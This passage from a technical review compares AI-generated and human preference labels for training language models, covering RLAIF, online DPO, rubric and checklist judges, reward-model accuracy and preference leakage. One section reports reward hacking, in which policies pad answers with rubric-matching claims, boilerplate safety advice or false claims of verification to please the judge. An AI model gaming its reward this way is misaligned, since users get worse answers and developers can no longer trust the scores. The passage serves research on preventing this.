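| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The percentages could come from fewer than 100 comparisons per task. Even so, 58 wins against 7 losses would produce the first row, and chance alone would be very unlikely to give that split. In a four-way test on summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, ordinary DPO 7%, a policy trained by RLHF 6% and one trained by RLAIF 3%. They had no single favorite in the remaining 26%.

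These results do not show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. The RLAIF policy was trained with the same annotator, PaLM 2 Large, and raters chose it about as rarely as the RLHF policy. The methods differed in when the annotator labeled responses and how the policy learned. AI labelers do have an advantage here, because people could hardly label samples fast enough. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, before the policy's behavior visibly changed.

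Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with the RLAIF reward model, instead of the live annotator, choosing between the policy's answers. This policy beat the ordinary RLAIF policy, so part of online DPO's lead came from the training algorithm. But it won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with the live annotator, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model. Both runs used pairwise choices and the same algorithm, which removes two of the differences in the d-RLAIF experiment. However, if Guo and colleagues built the reward model from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, as the earlier study did, the annotator was much larger. The policy trained with the annotator may have won because the annotator's judgments were fresher, because nothing was lost in distilling them into a reward model, or because the annotator was a more capable model.

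The annotator's size mattered a great deal. These are online DPO's win rates on summaries, again according to Gemini Pro:

| Live annotator | Against SFT | Against ordinary DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Online DPO with the smallest annotator lost to the RLAIF policy, whose reward model was trained on labels from PaLM 2 Large. A stale reward model trained on a good judge's labels was therefore more useful than live choices from a poor judge. This is hard to reconcile with staleness being the main cause of the d-RLAIF result, where the same small model did well as a live judge. The feedback format may help explain the difference, since Guo and colleagues asked the small model for pairwise choices and Lee and colleagues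 asked it for single scores. The algorithms and evaluators also differed, so this is only a plausible reading.

Online DPO wrote noticeably longer summaries, and both people and AI judges may favor length. When Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, raters still gave online DPO's higher scores within each group. The annotator's instructions could also control length. On helpful dialogue, asking it to prefer short answers reduced the average from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for very short ones reduced it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last barely above the SFT model's 3.19. A developer using a reward model would have had to collect new labels and train a new reward model for each change.

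### What the judge calls cost

Lee and colleagues used 123,000 Reddit posts and held out about 5%. Eight passes over the remaining 117,000 produce about 0.94 million summaries, if the policy writes one per post in each pass, and direct scoring needs a judge call for each summary. Labeling the 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 calls. By this count, direct scoring needs about five times as many judge calls.

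Each labeling call takes more compute than a scoring call. A pairwise prompt averaged 830 tokens and led to about 61 tokens of written reasoning. A scoring prompt contains one summary and a short instruction, and the judge only outputs probabilities for the next token. If the scoring prompt is half as long as the pairwise prompt, the judge processes about two and a half times as much text in total for scoring as for labeling.

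The reward model also has to score 0.94 million summaries. In the d-RLAIF experiment, the judge and the reward model were both versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so scoring took roughly the same amount of computation either way. Direct scoring probably took less computation overall, because the reward-model run also required labeling and training the reward model. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, direct scoring would take more, because 0.94 million calls to a large model would replace as many calls to a small one. Lee and colleagues chose the small judge for direct scoring to save computation.

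Online DPO requires even more calls. Each step used 128 pairs, or 256 calls if the annotator compared every pair in both orders. At that rate, 2,000 steps take about 512,000 calls, and the 12,000 steps shown in Guo and colleagues' training curves take about 3.1 million, roughly 17 times as many as labeling the whole OpenAI collection once.

Current judges can cost much more per call because they reason at length before giving a score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers treated direct training on the Opus scores as the upper limit on performance, but considered it impractical for ordinary training. They instead used Haiku as the judge and guided it with written feedback from Opus on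 a limited number of plans. Like a reward model, this limits calls to the expensive judge by using its feedback to guide a cheaper one.

### Rubrics and checklists instead of a single score

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide for itself what matters in an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* compares such scores with judgments based on criteria written for each question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In one version it checked each criterion separately, and the reward was

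$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data, but recommends all 780, meets criteria worth 1.7 and scores 0.32 out of 1, even though the reference answer warns against that dose. An answer that recommends 150 and explains the danger, but omits the calculation, meets criteria worth 2.6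 and scores 0.49.

The researchers had better results when the judge read all the criteria and gave one rating from 1 to 10. This also saves calls, since the rubrics average 7.5 criteria. In an experiment with training questions from HealthBench, the policies scored as follows on 1,000 held-out questions:

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
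| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Policies trained on rubrics had an advantage on HealthBench because it also grades answers by rubric, and because GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its multiple-choice science questions have known answers, so bias in the judge can't inflate the results. Rubrics improved accuracy there by up to 7% relative to plain scores, a smaller gain than on HealthBench.

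The judge's size still mattered even with rubrics. In a separate test with four judges, policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when trained with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% when trained on plain scores. The rubric raised the score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The researchers conclude that rubrics reduce the variation between judges, but the range narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

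*Rubrics as Rewards* did not include a trained reward model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with two trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of 130,000 real user prompts. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt and, as the judge, scored both answers on every requirement from 0 to 100. When a short program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a keyword was present, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They used the answer with the higher weighted total as the preferred one for DPO.

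For comparison, they had two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choose between answers, and they also tried the same 72B judge with a single overall score. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet specific requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers to general requests. The last two columns include corrections for style and length, respectively:

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
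|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, single score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only method that improved on the starting model on every benchmark. But Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, with a lead of more than four points on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is stronger than these results support. Checklists measure whether a response meets explicit requirements, and they worked best on prompts that had such requirements.

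The single-score judge did worse than both reward models on three of the four benchmarks and left the policy below its starting point on three. This result contrasts with the success of direct scoring at Google. The judge was probably far larger than PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 sampled scores for every answer, yet it missed obvious differences. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, it gave 100 points both to a correct sentence and to a garbled mixture of languages. When asked whether the translation was accurate and complete and whether the text was in Spanish, the same model gave the correct sentence 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

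The experiment compares ways of scoring answers and doesn't test live judging against distillation. All the methods labeled answers from the starting model before DPO began, so none scored the policy's later answers. The two reward models were trained on other preference data, not on the 72B judge's labels. Even in this setting, checklist scoring took about 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while training took about three. Sampling five scores per requirement instead of 25 cut scoring to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

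### When the policy learns to exploit the judge

Replacing the reward model does not end reward hacking. In early runs, the policy that Viswanathan and colleagues trained sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, which apparently satisfied enough of the checklist. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, and gave this requirement the maximum weight.

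Mahmoud and colleagues documented a more serious case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), they found that a judge given the rubric used in training preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who assessed the answers overall, without the rubric, preferred the starting model's on 78.4%.

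The rubrics made this possible. Criteria that reward the presence of some statement carried 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on criteria about what an answer should avoid declined. It wrote longer answers with many claims, some of which matched the rubric. It could meet safety criteria by adding a stock recommendation to see a doctor. A more careful judge would not have solved the problem, because the answers did contain the statements that the rubric rewarded.

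In other cases the judge's own preferences are at fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. The biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer has a quality of 0.7, and a flawed one has a quality of 0.4 but gains another 0.4 from a claim that it was carefully verified. The judge scores them 0.7 and 0.8 on average, so training favors the flawed answer. Averaging 25 ratings cuts the random error to a fifth but leaves the bias unchanged. A reward model distilled from this judge would probably learn the same bias.

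Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang and colleagues trained policies on medical and science rubrics and also had a stronger judge grade the answers. The policies learned to score higher with the training judge, but the stronger judge did not rate their answers as better. To counter this, the researchers removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy could not rely on the same criteria throughout. All answers to a prompt were graded on the same reduced rubric, which kept their rewards comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and lowered the reward on the full rubric only slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead checks rubrics for defects and repairs them before training.

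A flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy produces an answer that uses it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests whether the judge's mistakes and the starting policy's habits predict which flaws a policy will exploit. Of 174,760 answers that the starting policy wrote to a set of candidate problems, only 19 used a trick from any of 14 known families. At that rate, a run of a million answers would contain about 110 such answers if the policy never changed. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more common, so a trick that was too rare to show up in a small test before training can spread later.

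Trained reward models have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* cites earlier work in which optimizing a policy against a reward model improved the policy's real quality at first and then reduced it. No published comparison appears to have measured whether a live judge resists exploitation longer than a reward model distilled from it. There is a hint in Guo and colleagues' training curves, where online DPO's win rate over SFT kept rising through the run while ordinary DPO's fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. Gemini Pro did the grading and PaLM 2 Large the labeling, so the win rate did not simply measure how well the policy fit its own annotator's preferences, although the two Google models may share some biases.

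## Whether agreement with human labels predicts the trained model

Researchers often judge AI labels by how well they match human ones, because that takes far less work than training a policy. In the Google study, this shortcut would have given the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out pairs with human labels, and the ones trained on AI labels did worse on all three tasks:

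| Task | Accuracy after training on AI labels | Accuracy after training on human labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

Yet people rated the policies trained on AI labels about as good as those trained on human labels on the first two tasks, and better on the third. Lee and colleagues point out that the test favored human labels because the held-out choices came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on it by learning those annotators' habits, whether or not other people share them.

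### Two prompts that reversed the ranking

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarization policies that differed only in the AI labeler's prompt. They used the plainest prompt for one and the detailed prompt with written reasoning for the other.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices | 77.9% | 74.2% |
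| Policy's win rate against the other policy | 41% | 59% |
| Win rate after length correction | 45% | 55% |

The better policy had higher labeler agreement but a less accurate reward model. Lee and colleagues suspect that higher agreement leads to better policies, but they caution that two policies are too few to settle the question. The 1.9-point difference in agreement is also close to the margin of error for 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, although testing both prompts on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

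They do not explain why the reward models ranked in the opposite order. The plain prompt may have produced simpler judgments that a small reward model could reproduce more easily, while the detailed prompt may have captured qualities that mattered more to the final raters.

### Agreement and accuracy

A labeler can be more accurate than people and still disagree with them often. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that people choose it with probability $q_H$ and the AI labeler with probability $q_A$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

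$$a = q_H q_A + (1-q_H)(1-q_A)$$

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI labeler 90%, they agree on $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 74\%$ of pairs. Even a perfect labeler would agree with these people only 80% of the time.

Agreement would still rank AI labelers correctly under these assumptions, because it rises with $q_A$ as long as people are right more than half the time. The ranking can fail when mistakes overlap. Suppose an AI labeler is right on only 80% of pairs but makes half of its mistakes on the same pairs as people. Both are wrong on 10% of pairs and right on 70%, so they agree on 80%. This labeler is less accurate than the one above but agrees with people more often. Mistakes could overlap in this way if both people and the AI labeler favor long answers.

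Google's reward models predicted the crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic's data more often than Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those choices. This is only weak evidence that the workers had consistent preferences that the researchers did not share, because the pairs in the two comparisons may have differed in difficulty.

Lee and colleagues also take their labeler's 78% agreement with human labels on summaries as a sign of good labels, since Stiennon and colleagues found 73% to 77% agreement among people. That comparison is too generous, because the labeler was tested only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident.

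### Random noise and systematic errors

When mistakes are random, more data can make up for them. Count a label for answer A as +1 and a label for B as −1. If A is better and the labeler is right with probability $q$, the average label is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q-1$$

This average is the signal that the reward model can learn from. It is 0.56 for a labeler that is right 78% of the time and 0.254 for one that is right 62.7% of the time, the two agreement rates of PaLM 2 Large and Extra-Small. If any single feature of an answer explains only a small part of the choices, the random scatter is about the same for both labelers, and the number of pairs needed for equal precision depends on the square of the ratio:

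$$\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2 \approx 4.9$$

The smaller labeler would therefore need about 4.9 times as many pairs. These rates measure agreement with human labels, which also contain errors. If the human and AI errors are independent, $2a-1$ equals $(2q_H-1)(2q_A-1)$, so the human factor cancels from the ratio.

By this estimate, 92,000 labels from the Extra-Small model carry about as much information as 19,000 from the Large one. That could explain why the two policies did almost equally well, if 19,000 good labels are enough to learn what makes a Reddit summary better. But random noise is a poor explanation for the two-prompt result, because raising agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% is worth only about 15% more data, which would be unlikely to produce a 59% win rate. The prompts probably led to different kinds of mistakes.

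This arithmetic fails when the errors are systematic. Suppose two labelers are each right on 78% of pairs. One makes mistakes at random, and the other is wrong exactly when the worse answer is much longer, which happens in 22% of pairs. With enough labels from the first, a reward model can learn the correct ranking for every kind of pair, because most labels of each kind are correct. With labels from the second, it learns to score much longer answers higher, and ten times as many labels would reinforce that error.

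Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse. The policy earns more reward by writing longer answers, so the kind of answer that the reward model misjudges becomes more common than it was in the original pairs. Labeler agreement would still be 78% in both cases, because it is measured on the original pairs.

Whether an error acts as noise also depends on how developers use the labels. Position bias is systematic in the labeler, but randomizing the order of the answers turns it into noise for the reward model. A preference for length depends on the answer itself, so reversing the order does not remove it. It also matters which pairs the labeler gets wrong. In Tao and Li's experiment, labels from a small labeler that erred mostly on close pairs produced a much better policy than human labels reversed at random at the same rate.

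### Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the noise in AI labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted a cheap simulation where researchers could test training methods before paying for human labels, so they tried to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their preferences.

A version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 examples produced the pairs by answering 10,000 further instructions. To label them, the researchers built 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models, varying the prompts, worked examples and number of pairs per query. They then reversed 25% of the labels at random. Before the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. A separate crowdworker agreed with that vote 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time.

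Dubois and colleagues added variation to their simulated labels because labels from one GPT-4 prompt were too consistent. One annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. Policies trained with human labels improved as they earned more reward and then got worse, which is known as over-optimization. Policies trained with the single-prompt labels did not show this decline, so a developer who relied on those labels might have trained a policy for too long. The noisy simulated labels reproduced the decline.

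Their explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Random labeling errors average out only in a large dataset. With 10,000 pairs, some remain as fixed errors in the reward model, which the policy can exploit.

The simulation was good at ranking methods. Across 11 systems, the ranking in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. The researchers then had people compare policies trained with PPO on each kind of label against text-davinci-003:

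| Labels used for training | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (SFT model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random reversals | 43% |

By the arithmetic above, reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the simulated annotators' agreement from 65% to 57.5% and halves the signal, so 10,000 pairs are only as informative as 2,500 without the reversals. But noise does not fully explain why people saw no improvement over SFT. When the simulated annotators were the judges, the best policy trained on their noisy labels won 47% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, up from 37% for the SFT model. Training had taught the policy something that the simulated annotators liked and people did not, which suggests that their preferences differ systematically.

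The comparison between people and GPT-4 suggests the same. Human labels were less consistent than GPT-4's but trained the policy that people preferred. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of raters. Dubois and colleagues used the same pool of 16 crowdworkers to label the training pairs and judge the policies, while Google had new raters judge its policies. The crowdworkers liked longer answers, and PPO made answers more than twice as long as the SFT model's, but the researchers did not correct these win rates for length. The 5-point gap is also uncertain. With 805 instructions, its 95% interval is about ±5 points if the two sets of ratings are independent.

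AlpacaFarm is a modest counterexample to the tie Google found between AI and human feedback. Its GPT-4 labels agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but the policy trained on them appeared to be worse than the one trained on human labels.

### Reward model accuracy in later experiments

Later studies have tested many reward models at once. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. How well its scores predicted downstream performance depended on how they used the reward model.

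In the first experiment, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a model that was not trained further. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. The second experiment used 17 reward models to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with PPO. A very low benchmark score suggested that the trained policy would be poor, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. These policies averaged about 60 on nine tests, up from 54.1 before training.

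A mismatch between the reward model and the policy did more harm than a moderately low benchmark score. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the policy when they were trained from a different starting model than the policy was. Results also fell sharply when a reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO.

These findings may explain Google's puzzling result. Both of Google's reward models were from the PaLM 2 Extra-Small family and were trained on the same pairs, so neither had an obvious advantage in fit. Accuracies of 74% and 79% may both have been high enough for training to work. However, the two accuracy scales are not comparable, and Malik and colleagues did not compare human and AI labels.

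*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive relationship between reward model accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Its reward models were small and scored relevance, factuality and completeness, so the result may not apply to general assistants.

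*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between results on three benchmarks and results after PPO. These values are consistent with only six reward models having been ranked. If so, even 0.37 would be statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

One reason for such weak relationships is that accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of a reward model's scores for the policy's answers also affects training. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 0.50 and 0.52, while another scores them 0.2 and 0.9. Both rank the answers the same way, but the first gives the policy a much weaker push toward the better one, and the penalty for drifting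 from the SFT model can cancel most of that push.

### Correcting AI labels with a smaller human set

If systematic errors are the main danger, a developer can use some human labels to estimate and remove them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* develops this idea for a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human labels. The AI labeler also labels the human set, which shows where the two differ. The corrected loss is

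$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair, $\hat z$ is the AI label and $z$ is the human one. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the answers in the two sets, and it equals 1 if the same model wrote both.

The bracket is zero when the labels agree. When they disagree, it is $-\log\sigma(-d)+\log\sigma(d)=d$, where $d$ is the policy's margin in favor of the human choice, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The formula subtracts the bracket, so training lowers the loss by increasing this margin. If an AI labeler favors long answers, most disagreements will involve a short answer that people preferred. The correction then makes good short answers more probable, including on prompts that people never labeled.

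The method, called DDPO, rests on several assumptions. Human choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy must be able to represent the preferences behind them, and the answers must have probabilities above some minimum $\epsilon$. Under these conditions, the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

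Here $v$ measures how complex the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and the last term reflects errors in the estimated weights. Agreement has a practical use again in this formula, because higher agreement means fewer human labels are needed to keep the middle term small. At 25% disagreement, the factor of $\nu$ reduces that term as much as quadrupling the number of human labels would. The formula is useful for seeing how the error shrinks but not for estimating its size, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability and $1/\epsilon$ is enormous.

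To test the method, the researchers took public preference data, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI labeler, and restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test on dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The policies' win rates against the datasets' reference answers, at the lower of two sampling temperatures, were:

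| Labels used for DPO | Summaries, random reversals | Dialogue, random reversals | Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Mixed labels, uncorrected | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| All original or stand-in human labels | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between the mixed labels and the full human set when the errors were random reversals, but about 60% when the labels came from a real model. The two Qwen models disagreed on 37.6% of pairs, close to the 40% in the random tests, so the amount of disagreement does not explain the difference. The kind of errors may explain it, but the candidate pairs also changed, as did the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in the random tests and Qwen3-30B in the test with model labels.

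The random tests reveal little about systematic bias, despite the paper's title. They also lack a baseline policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels, and discarding the AI labels in this way might have worked nearly as well. Labels that are right 60% of the time have a signal of 0.2, so each carries about 4% (0.2 squared) as much information as a correct one. By that estimate, the AI labels on the other 80% of the dataset are worth about as much as correct labels on 3.2% of it.

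A second method, DIPO, does not need the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the AI judge's estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, then adjusts it by the average difference between human and AI choices. The error formula multiplies the judge's error by the error in the weights, so the remaining bias is small if either the judge or the weights are accurate. The claim that DIPO makes the best possible use of the data is harder to apply, because it requires the judge's error to vanish as the data grow, which would not happen with a fixed judge that has a systematic bias.

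All of DIPO's experiments used models in place of people, and its gains were smaller. On summaries with randomly reversed labels, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while the full set of stand-in human labels reached 85.3%. A simpler offline method without the correction reached 73.1%.

Both methods move the policy toward the human labels, including any systematic faults in them. If Google had used either method in its harmlessness training, it would have moved the policy toward the choices of Anthropic's red-team workers, which had trained the policy that gave more harmful answers. A developer who uses human labels to correct an AI labeler therefore needs people who judge by the standard the finished policy should meet.

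## Comparisons in which an AI model also judges the result

How well a trained policy scores also depends on who judges it. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have a language model compare the policies' answers. If that model shares the AI labeler's preferences, a policy trained on AI labels can score well even if people don't like its answers any better.

The Bradley-Terry model can illustrate how much an AI judge's results may differ from people's. Suppose one policy leads another by $q$ in quality, as people see it, and by $t$ in features that only the AI judge rewards, such as a certain layout. People prefer the first policy with probability $\sigma(q)$, and the AI judge prefers it with probability $\sigma(q+t)$. If $q=-0.3$ and $t=0.5$, the first policy wins 43% of comparisons with people and 55% with the AI judge. Training on the same judge's labels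 tends to raise $t$, because those labels reward the same features.

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, for example, saw a gain from training on their own labels that people did not.

### Who judged the policies

| Study | AI labeler | Final judge | Possible tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | People | A language model helped choose which versions people saw |
| Li and colleagues (Tencent) | ChatGPT | People | Toward detail and style |
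| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude | The same model | Toward the critic's preferences |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M | A separate reward model, with a GPT-4 check | Toward the preferences behind the reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Toward preferences that both AI models share |

The Tencent evaluation had good safeguards beyond hiding which model wrote each answer. The outside team did not know what the study was about, three reviewers voted on each result, and another checked and corrected the results. But the rating criteria included detail, coherence and structure as well as helpfulness and honesty, so a win rate from human raters can also reflect style.

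That study also shows that a judge with the labeler's preferences would have missed a decline in the quality of the answers. During training, the reward model trained on ChatGPT's labels gave the policy higher and higher scores on both training and test prompts, while people found fewer and fewer of its answers satisfactory. If the researchers had relied on the reward model alone, they would have kept training.

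Sharma and colleagues used the same critic, with the same prompt template, to label the training pairs and judge the final answers. Their test therefore measured how well a policy matched the critic's preferences, which is what AI feedback trains a policy to do. SFT on the critic's answers trains for this less directly, since a model does not always write the answer it would rank highest. By this reasoning, using the same critic for both should have favored AI feedback, which makes its failure to beat SFT more telling.

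Tao and Li chose evaluators with no obvious link to their small labeler. They report consistent results with other reward models, so the near-tie between human and AI labels does not depend on one evaluator. However, every reward model is trained on someone's preferences and could favor policies trained on similar ones. Their GPT-4 check was more independent but used only 100 prompts per policy, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. It also covered only policies trained on OPT-125M's labels, so the finding that these labels worked slightly better than GPT-4's is supported only by reward-model scores.

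### How large the bias can be

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an AI judge favors models trained on data from a related model. It distinguishes three ways the judge and the model that generates the data can be related: they are the same model, one descends from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

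In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used pretrained versions of the students because instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other models' output. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

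Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for the same student, so each fraction shows how far a judge rates its own student above that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% of the time when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rating is 24% above it. If there are no ties, Gemini's rating of its own student is also 24% above the average for that student, so the score is 24%.

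The measured scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% is large enough for the two judges to pick different winners. Every high score involves Gemini, although the researchers conclude that the bias is widespread. GPT-4o and Llama may not have favored their own students, or their preferences may have been so similar that each favored the other's student as much as its own. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it detects only bias on which the judges differ. It can also be positive without favoritism, for example if GPT-4o's student is better and Gemini is too weak a judge to detect the difference.

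Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The bias shrank as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
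| Same family, older versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias also grew with the share of the generator's answers in the training data. The researchers mixed in answers from humans or other models and found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and larger on writing and programming.

The judges did not appear to recognize their students. When asked directly, they did about as well as guessing. A small trained classifier, however, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognizable habits. To see which habits mattered, the researchers had another model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, changing the format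 lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. (The starting score differs from the earlier one because Gemini 2.0 had replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.)

### Labels carry less bias than answers

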